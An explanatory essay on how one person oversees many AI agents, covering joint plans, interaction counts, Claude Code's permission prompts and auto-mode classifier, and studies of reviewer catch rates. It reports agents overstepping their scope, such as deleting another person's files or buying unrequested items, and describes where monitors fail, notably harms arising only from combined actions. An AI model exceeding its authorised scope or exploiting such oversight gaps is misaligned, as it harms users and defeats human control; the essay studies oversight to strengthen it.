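# One Human Approving the Combined Plans of Many AI Agents

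## What changes when one person approves plans that take effect together

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as booking a room, editing files, sending email or moving money. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes the core of an agent as a loop: the agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. Many products pause this loop for an approval request, which asks a person to allow or refuse an action before it happens.

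When several agents send requests to the same person, that person is deciding both whether to allow each action and whether to allow them in combination. The actions often affect the same bank account, calendar or codebase. The joint plan is the set of everything the agents will do if the person approves every request. The joint outcome is the result of the approved actions taking effect together. It can be bad even when each request was fine, because of interaction, which means that the effect of one agent's action depends on what another agent does.

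A volunteer is organising a street party with 100 pounds and five agents. One morning, the first agent asks to book the community hall, the second to order sandwiches and the third to hire speakers, each for 40 pounds. The fourth, which tidies the shared folder, asks to delete an old address file. The fifth asks to email the invitations using the addresses in that file. Each request looks reasonable on its own, because 40 pounds is well within the budget and the address file looks like clutter. But if the volunteer approves all five, the party costs 120 pounds, and if the fourth agent deletes the file before the fifth uses it, the invitations can't be sent.

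The organiser could have read every request twice and still missed this. Reid and colleagues write that multi-agent failures "do not decompose across individual agents", so whoever governs the agents has to look at the whole system. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a paper on security rules for agents' tool use, similarly argues that checking single actions is the easier part, and that individually plausible actions may become unsafe in combination.

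An experimental feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the same arrangement as the imaginary party. One session leads a team of others. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the teammates' permission prompts all appear in the lead session, where the user answers them. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates for most work, and approving common operations in advance if there are too many prompts.

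Agents can also interact without anyone putting them in a team. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found none that deliberately connected different agents across business functions through explicit protocols. But agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. A reviewer may then not know that a joint plan exists.

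### An action, a plan, a batch or a standing rule

"Approve" can mean at least four things, and they differ in how much of the joint plan the reviewer gets to see.

The smallest unit of approval is a single action. A typical Claude Code prompt shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", with the exact command underneath, and asks whether to proceed. A plain "Yes" lets that command run once. The prompt shows the reviewer that action in full detail, but not what the other agents are waiting to do.

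A plan covers several steps by one agent. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and explore, but it normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves a written plan. The approval prompt described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lets the user either check each edit or let the agent continue without routine prompts, so approval can be the start of the user's review or nearly the end of it. A plan is also only a forecast, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. When five agents each submit a plan, every plan can be sensible on its own and the combination can still be bad.

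In an agent team, Claude Code approves a teammate's plan as soon as it reaches the lead session, and nobody reviews it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, so the user keeps some control over individual actions, but not over the plan as a whole.

Batching means putting several requests before the reviewer for one decision. If the party organiser had seen all five requests on one sheet, the overspend would have been fairly obvious. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for agents. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all of it as a diff, a display of every changed line, so that the user can judge related actions together. Batching helps less when the requests are unrelated. If fifty requests concern fifty different customers, the reviewer has nothing to compare, and having to give one answer for the whole batch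 makes it awkward to refuse a single request.

A standing rule approves actions that no agent has proposed yet. Claude Code offers one on many prompts as "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic explains that choosing this for a shell command saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository, while permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. What a rule allows depends on its wording. For example, `git log *` allows only commands that list past changes, while `git *` allows everything that the version-control program Git can do. Claude Code offers the "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can show the user everything the rule would allow.

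That safeguard addresses how broad a single rule is. It cannot address how the permitted actions will combine with other actions, because those do not exist yet. Suppose the party organiser had let each agent spend up to 40 pounds without asking. That rule is cautious for one agent, but with five agents it authorises 200 pounds in total, which the organiser never saw or chose.

### How fast the combinations grow

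If each of n agents has k options for its next move, there are kⁿ possible joint plans, because any option of one agent can be combined with any option of the others. Ten agents with four options each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint plans. A person who spent ten seconds on each plan would need about 121 days of continuous work to review them all. An eleventh agent with four options would multiply both the number of plans and the review time by four.

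*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same growth in training teams of agents by trial and error. The number of joint actions grows exponentially, which generally makes it intractable to represent or learn a single rule that chooses for the whole team at once.

The figure kⁿ matters most to someone who has to write rules or run tests before the agents have picked their moves. A reviewer with ten requests on the screen faces only one joint plan. She has to consider where in that plan an interaction could occur, and two other counts describe this.

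One thing that changes is the number of pairs of agents. Each of the n agents can pair with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

The other count is the number of groups of two or more agents. Each agent is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ groups for n agents. Subtracting the n groups with one agent and the one empty group leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1. For ten agents, this is 1,024 − 10 − 1 = 1,013.

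| Agents | Pairs | Groups of two or more | Joint plans with 4 options each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 26 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The number of pairs of plans grows quickly with the number of agents, but one person can still check them all. At ten seconds each, the 45 pairs among ten agents take seven and a half minutes, and the 4,950 pairs among a hundred take almost 14 hours. Checking every possible group of plans becomes impractical for one person somewhere between ten and twenty agents.

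### Why checking pairs is not enough

A reviewer who checks plans only in pairs can miss a problem that appears when all of them are combined. In the party example, the hall, food and music cost 40 pounds each. Any two cost 80 pounds, which fits the budget of 100, but all three cost 120. A reviewer who checked every pair would approve all three and overspend.

Gupta and colleagues give an example in which exactly two of five drones must climb to relay a radio signal. If each drone decides independently and with the same probability, the best probability is 2/5, and even then exactly two drones climb only 34.56% of the time. A reviewer can't check a constraint like this by inspecting a single agent's action, because one drone's request to climb doesn't show whether it is the second climber or the third. A controller who names the two drones gets it right every time, which is a decent argument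 for assigning roles before the requests start.

In ordinary software, one or two conditions account for most failures, three or more account for progressively fewer, and all or nearly all failures involve at most six, according to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a summary of studies by NIST, the US standards agency. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report the underlying figures. Of 109 cases in a set of product recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97%. Only three needed more than two conditions, and the most complicated needed four. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

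The "conditions" in these studies are input settings of one program, such as an altitude of zero together with a low volume, not the actions of separate agents. If agents failed the way programs do, checking pairs would catch most failures, though NIST warns that checking pairs is not enough. Totals don't follow this pattern. If ten agents each spend 11 pounds, any nine of them spend 99 and all ten spend 110, so checking any smaller group would not reveal that the ten together exceed a limit of 100 pounds.

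Even with the limit of six, a human reader could not check every combination, because a hundred agents contain 1,192,052,400 groups of exactly six. Software testers can manage because a single run of a program covers a great many combinations at once, but someone reading requests has no such shortcut.

### When the growth does no harm

Checking a combined plan is often easier than these numbers suggest. In the budget example, every pair of requests passes, but adding all three reveals the problem (40 + 40 + 40 = 120). For a hundred agents, the sum takes 99 additions, while the number of groups has 31 digits. One sum is enough because only the total matters to the budget. Limits on emails per hour or seats in a room work the same way. Someone has to know that the limit exists, and someone has to keep a running total, including whatever standing rules have already allowed.

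Review is easier still when the agents are independent, meaning that no agent's action changes the effect of another's. The joint outcome is then just the separate outcomes together, so a reviewer who judges each request well has judged them all. It can help to arrange the work so that this is true or nearly true. Anthropic advises users to give each teammate its own set of files, because two teammates who edit the same file overwrite each other's work. Separate files do not guarantee independence, since code that works alone can still fail after a merge. The food and music agents also shared no files, but they drew on the same budget.

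Sparse interaction, where each agent affects only a few others, falls between these cases. If each of a hundred agents interacts with at most three others, the approver has to check at most 100 × 3 / 2 = 150 pairs instead of 4,950. The number of pairs then grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than its square. Researchers who train teams of agents also use this structure. They draw a graph that links agents whose actions affect each other, and they score the team's choice using only terms for individual agents and pairs. Gupta and colleagues point out that such scores cannot, in general, capture coordination among larger groups without becoming intractable again.

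### The conflict graph, and why choosing can be hard

Requests for approval can be drawn as a conflict graph, in which each request is a point and a line joins any two requests that the reviewer cannot both approve. The party's conflict graph has five points and one line, between deleting the address file and sending the invitations. (That line disappears if the organiser can force the invitations to go first.) The three purchases have no lines between them because no two of them conflict. A reviewer could therefore use the graph to spot the lost addresses, but would still need to add up the costs of the purchases to spot the overspend.

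Once the graph is drawn, the reviewer can quickly check a proposed set of approvals by making sure that no line connects two approved requests. Finding the best set is harder. Suppose one request conflicts with four others, which do not conflict among themselves. A reviewer who takes requests in order of arrival and sees that one first will approve only it, although she could have approved the other four instead.

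Mathematicians call the largest set of points with no two joined by a line a maximum independent set. Finding one is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that worked on every graph would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In general, it is hard even to guarantee finding a set whose size is within a fixed factor of the largest.

This difficulty matters little for small teams. With ten requests, a computer can try all 1,024 subsets in an instant. The best exact method as of 2017 takes time that grows roughly as 1.2ⁿ for n requests. Setting overheads aside, that is about 80 million steps for 100 requests, which a computer can do easily but a person can't. For 1,000 requests, the number of steps has 80 digits. The difficulty matters for large fleets with complicated conflicts, and for anyone who tries to choose by eye.

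Many real conflicts have a simple structure that makes the largest compatible set easier to find. If every request is for the same hall, with fixed start and end times, and requests conflict when their times overlap, the reviewer can find that set by approving the request that finishes earliest, refusing every request that overlaps with it, and repeating the process with those that remain. Fast exact methods also exist when the requests are deletions and reads, and every conflict is between a deletion and a read. Separate clusters of conflicts help most. Thirty requests have 2³⁰, or just over a billion, possible subsets. If the conflicts fall into ten separate clusters of three requests, the reviewer can settle one cluster at a time, considering eight subsets in each and 80 in total.

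In practice, getting the graph is probably the harder problem. Somebody has to know that the invitations agent reads the file the tidying agent plans to delete, and neither request has to mention it. One control Reid and colleagues suggest is a view that shows overseers how information flows between agents. This would show the reviewer where to look for lines in the graph, though it would not include all of them.

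### The person who answers

Everything so far assumes that the reviewer reads the last request as carefully as the first. Reviewer fatigue is the fall in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate. Mitchell and colleagues, among others, call it approval fatigue when users stop paying close attention to the permission prompts they approve. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Both lower the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses. Researchers have measured this rate for permission prompts.

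The obvious way to reduce fatigue is to ask the person for fewer decisions, either by setting standing rules or by handing routine decisions to a machine. On its Pro, Max and Team plans, Anthropic now normally starts Claude Code in a mode where a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Most entries on the classifier's default block list describe single actions, such as production deployments or mass deletion of cloud storage.

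Sending the reviewer fewer prompts keeps them fresher but shows them less of the joint plan, and showing more of the plan gives them more to read. The party organiser had only five requests and plenty of time, and still spent 120 pounds. Someone with a perfect running total could still have 400 requests in the queue. So when one person answers for many machines, whether coding agents, robotaxis or aircraft, it is necessary to ask separately whether the person can keep up and whether they can see how the machines' plans combine.

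## How often people catch a dangerous action in Claude Code's permission prompts

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files in its working directory freely, but it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer such as "delete this folder". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), these prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day, often in the middle of other work.

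Auto mode sends most of those decisions to the classifier instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading and searching files need no review, and neither do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control. Narrow standing rules still apply, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and changes to files outside the project.

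The classifier works in two steps. A quick check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons before deciding. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

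After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code on every paid plan.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen was different, so approving it did no damage.

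The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
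|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier can stop a command, together they stop 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone catches 89.0%, and the person alone catches 13.6%.

The testers were also worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some of the commands were probably hard for both to recognize as dangerous. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, so a few deceptive ones could account for much of the gap.

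The total of 943 also assumes that a refusal from either the person or the classifier is enough to block a command. If the person could overrule the classifier, and read blocked commands no more carefully than the testers read theirs, the pair would stop only the 137 commands that both refused. That figure is pessimistic, since a warning from the classifier would presumably make most people check more carefully, but it still matters whether the person can cancel the classifier's refusals or only add to them.

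In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a developer's commentary on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. The number of harmless commands that the testers refused is also missing. A reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

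### Fatigue explains only part of it

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

This large relative fall matters for anyone supervising several agents, because five agents that each send ten prompts an hour reach fifty prompts in one hour, while a single agent takes five. But the testers did badly even at the start. Breaks and shorter sessions could at best have kept them as alert as they were early on, and they would still have missed about five in every six dangerous commands.

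Fatigue may not explain all of the fall. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, and Anthropic does not say whether it timed the swap at random.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. In addition, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If the testers had behaved like that, far more than one in seven of them should have stopped at a clearly dangerous command. A third of the respondents admitted they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think that figure is probably an underestimate.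 One interviewee told them, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

### Other reviewers do better

The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. Someone whose own files are at risk might read more closely. But people are often more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them, so the test could have underestimated or overestimated how often people catch a dangerous action.

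An experiment with different people and different prompts found a much higher catch rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who approved or denied each action separately blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

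Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. The session took about eleven minutes, and supervising was the participants' only job. More than a third of the actions should have been refused, so people had reason to expect trouble, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many ordinary ones. The overreach was also milder. Most participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which is a much less serious mistake than approving a destructive command. The two catch rates therefore don't measure the same thing, but 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human reviewers.

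Yan also tested two ways of asking people less often, and neither improved their catch rate. For 44 participants, a model allowed eight routine actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Although most of the requests they saw were bad, these participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. Another 35 participants wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Including the actions their rules blocked automatically, they stopped 97 of 245 cases of overreach, or 39.6%. The sessions were too short to show much about fatigue, but they are evidence against the idea that people automatically judge prompts better when they get fewer of them.

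### What people do on real projects

Anthropic says users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it reported in March. It thinks this suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't show how often people catch harmful requests. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 995, or 99.5%. A reviewer who refused 30 of the 1,000 at random would approve fewer, 97%, even though they would have only a 3% chance of catching each harmful request. The experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

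Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic infers that people scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, but many rejections could be ordinary requests for improvements, because the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell Claude what to change. Experiments on plan approval test people's judgement more directly.

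Many users have stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of those rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. For these users, auto mode adds review where there was little or none. But in March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

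Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

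These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which can distort the comparison between auto and manual mode. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and 381 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3% even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic does not give the numbers needed to rule this out.

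People also choose which mode to use, and Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but returns to manual review for work that touches other teams. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can go badly wrong, regardless of who reviews it.

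Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). This commercial interest makes outside tests of the classifier more valuable, but it doesn't make Anthropic's counts wrong, and the gap between 143 and 937 is too big for small biases to explain.

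### When the danger depends on what the user meant

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and two competing products on routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The requests often did not say exactly what the agent was allowed to act on. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions (54%) that were outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 that were within it. The other two products approved 80% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions.

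In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose files. The agent proposed deleting another person's, and the checker approved. The command wasn't obviously dangerous, and it was wrong only because the task was supposed to cover the user's own files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions by the three products' agents, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

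Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The improvement is clear, but the percentages are rough because there were only 24 out-of-scope actions. Three rounds of checking those actions under the original requests gave 13, 10 and 16 misses. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they received the scope statements at the start.

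Anthropic had seen a similar weakness in a March test, where the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

A human reviewer should have an advantage here, because the user knows whose files the request was about and the classifier can only infer it. Anthropic's experiment could not show that advantage, because its commands were dangerous by anyone's standards and the testers had no project of their own to protect. But the user can make better use of this knowledge by writing the rule down once, before the agent starts, than by checking every prompt for violations.

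### Commands that are harmful only together

All these experiments score one action at a time. The testers had to recognise a command that was dangerous by itself, so the results don't measure how often people notice that two acceptable commands would do harm together. The classifier's 89% doesn't cover such combinations either.

Auto mode does check some combinations of actions within one agent's work. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does. It also treats chained commands as a single action. When an agent starts a subagent, the classifier checks the task it hands over, then reviews everything the subagent did once it finishes. Anthropic has since added a review of the messages agents send each other.

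These checks cover one agent or one message at a time, so each of the street party's three purchases could still pass even if together they exceed the budget. The work of Yang and colleagues suggests that the organiser should state the budget in every agent's instructions, but the classifier would still need a running total to apply it.

A person doesn't necessarily have a better view of the agents' combined work. A practitioner told Salerno and colleagues in an interview that it is impossible to see what the subagents are doing when several agents work at once. An engineer running three or four parallel sessions receives few routine prompts from any of them, so he may find out how their work combines only when he checks in.

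### Prompts that show the command but not its effect

Even a careful reviewer can judge only what the prompt contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses that could cause it. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to decide, with six reports involving both.

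One such prompt was for the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on one line. More informative displays, such as diffs, usually accompany file edits.

Public complaints are a poor basis for estimating how often agents cause damage, because people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a recovered file. The count of 80 against 31 also doesn't prove that missing review matters more than bad prompts. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two are connected, because frequent prompts that people can't interpret lead them to allow everything.

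Their remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area. The agent can run most commands without asking, and at the end the user sees which files it added, changed or deleted and decides whether to keep the changes. The system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. Zhong and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions.

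A list of effects shows the joint outcome more closely than a series of commands does. If the party organiser's agents had all worked in one staging area, the list would have shown that the address file was missing before it was lost for good. The method works for files, but it can't take back a payment or an email. The user also has to read one long list at the end, and a tired reader can approve that as carelessly as a prompt.

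### Supporting the reviewer instead of replacing them

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by having a machine make most of the decisions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should instead design agents around what a human overseer needs. They were not responding to the August experiment, but their argument implies that the 13.6% figure could reflect a badly designed reviewing task as much as poor reviewers. Yan's higher figure, from a short session with plain descriptions, gives this interpretation some support.

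Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who rely on automation get less practice at the work, so they become worse at spotting the automation's mistakes and are least prepared when something unusual happens. The paper traces this idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Proposed changes cover both the software and the workplace. At important moments, the agent could ask the reviewer what assumption their approval rests on, or offer several options instead of a yes or no. Machines could check whatever needs no judgement. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate reviewers, and make sure that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it.

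Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output, as Anthropic did with its swapped prompt, to see whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers who miss an error could then be given a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way.

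A harder problem is that users may not tolerate the extra effort. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and sometimes turned the prompts off. Extra questions at every step would probably lead more people to turn them off. The proposals look more promising if they apply only to a few important decisions, with a classifier or a staging area handling the rest. Most of the proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, though, and Mitchell and colleagues call for tests with agents. A direct test would be to repeat the August experiment with redesigned prompts and measure how much the catch rate rises.

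Auto mode doesn't remove the need for a capable reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where missing a dangerous action would do the most harm. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, people will be less practiced at these reviews as they hand more of the routine decisions to the classifier.

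## How much agent work one person can review at Anthropic

Each tester in Anthropic's permission experiment supervised one agent. Many Anthropic employees direct several at once, and the company has published a study of how this has changed their work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) concludes that human attention is now the bottleneck for what the agents produce. The researchers used employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, Slack messages and interviews with 17 employees. Anthropic released totals but no raw data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

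### Six agent hours for each human hour

By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, counting only interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs. In the research teams, the ratio was 19 to one, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit*, a newsletter article about the study (Dominguez, 2026).

Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a detailed Korean summary, explains how the researchers counted human and agent hours. They calculated human hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week. They calculated agent hours by adding up the time that agents and any subagents spent generating text and using tools, so an employee whose session runs five subagents for an hour adds at least five agent hours. The researchers left out waits of more than 30 minutes, so shorter waits may count as agent work.

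At six agent hours to each employee hour, an employee with a 40-hour week directs 240 hours of agent work. If she spent half her week reviewing it, she would have five minutes for each agent hour. Agents can run overnight, so the ratio doesn't mean that each employee has six agents working throughout the workday. Employees who work more than 40 hours also make the true ratio lower.

### What counts as waiting for a person

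Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for human input. This figure depends heavily on which waits are counted, so it is not a simple measure of how far people have fallen behind.

Suppose an agent works for an hour. The employee answers four of its requests after 15 minutes each and leaves a fifth for three hours while she is in meetings. The agent has waited four hours out of five, or 80% of the time. If the researchers dropped waits of more than 30 minutes, the same session would be 50% idle. Park mentions that cut-off for counting agent hours but not for calculating the idle share, so the 80% may include lunches, meetings and perhaps nights.

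An agent "waiting for input" may need permission, have a question, or have finished its task and have nothing else to do. Only some of these waits delay useful work. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

Some idle time is a good sign for safety, because an agent waiting for approval isn't doing anything its user hasn't allowed. Anthropic could nearly eliminate the waiting by letting every agent proceed without asking, but that would not give anyone more time to review the work.

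### More text than anyone can read

The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. They assumed that each output token, the unit of text a model produces, equals 0.75 words and that people read 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports the results for four groups of staff. The word counts below follow from the same assumptions.

| Group | Reading time per person per week | Share of a 40-hour week | Words |
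|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% | 6,360,000 |

The study's headline figure of half a working week is for non-technical employees. An engineer or researcher would need more than ten working weeks to read one week's output, and could read about 9% of it in 40 hours.

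A reviewer doesn't need to read all of this, because agents write drafts that they later replace, and a long search can be skipped if its result is easy to check. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and checking code or a contract takes longer. The estimate also leaves no time for comparing the agents' outputs, which is how a reviewer would find interactions between them.

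Anthropic's engineers evidently leave most of the text unread, but the study found no sign that their code suffered. It compared agent-written and handwritten code from the same person, month and directory. Engineers deleted or reverted both at similar rates. This is reassuring about ordinary quality, but engineers can only revert a fault they notice. If people read agents' code less carefully, some faulty code will stay in place and count as a success.

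### Agents that all sound urgent

The volume would be easier to handle if agents made clear which requests mattered. One engineer in the study compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein relates this to older research on automation, which holds that a good machine teammate needs some model of what the people around it are doing and what they believe. Without one, an agent can't judge when to interrupt, and the person has to open every request to see whether it matters.

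Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents, work that Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". These tools include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, agents that review each other's output, and dashboards that monitor long runs. An automatic classifier used a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries to classify each chat as being about managing agents or about the work itself. The share about managing agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In infrastructure teams it was 29%.

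These figures are shares of sessions, not working hours. Asking Claude for a monitoring script adds a session to the count, but an afternoon spent answering permission prompts in ordinary coding sessions may add nothing. The figures are therefore better evidence that people are building ways to manage agents than of how much time supervision takes.

### From approving actions to watching for trouble

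People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic examined this in a study of millions of interactions, published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does after one message from the user.)

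The two findings are consistent, because someone who approves every step can stop the agent at any prompt and has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets it run has to step in when it goes wrong. The figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes, since people also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds. People who keep using Claude Code for hundreds of sessions may also have trusted it more from the beginning.

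The change matters more when one person has several agents. An agent that needs approval stops until its user answers, while one under observation keeps working when she looks elsewhere. If she has six sessions open and checks each for two minutes in turn, every agent works unwatched for ten minutes at a time. Checking that often may be enough to notice that an agent has misunderstood its task, but not to stop a command that deletes a folder in a second.

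Watching sessions one at a time is also a poor way to notice interactions between agents. The street-party organiser could be reading the invitations agent's sensible draft while the tidying agent deletes the addresses. By the time she stops one agent, others may have used its work.

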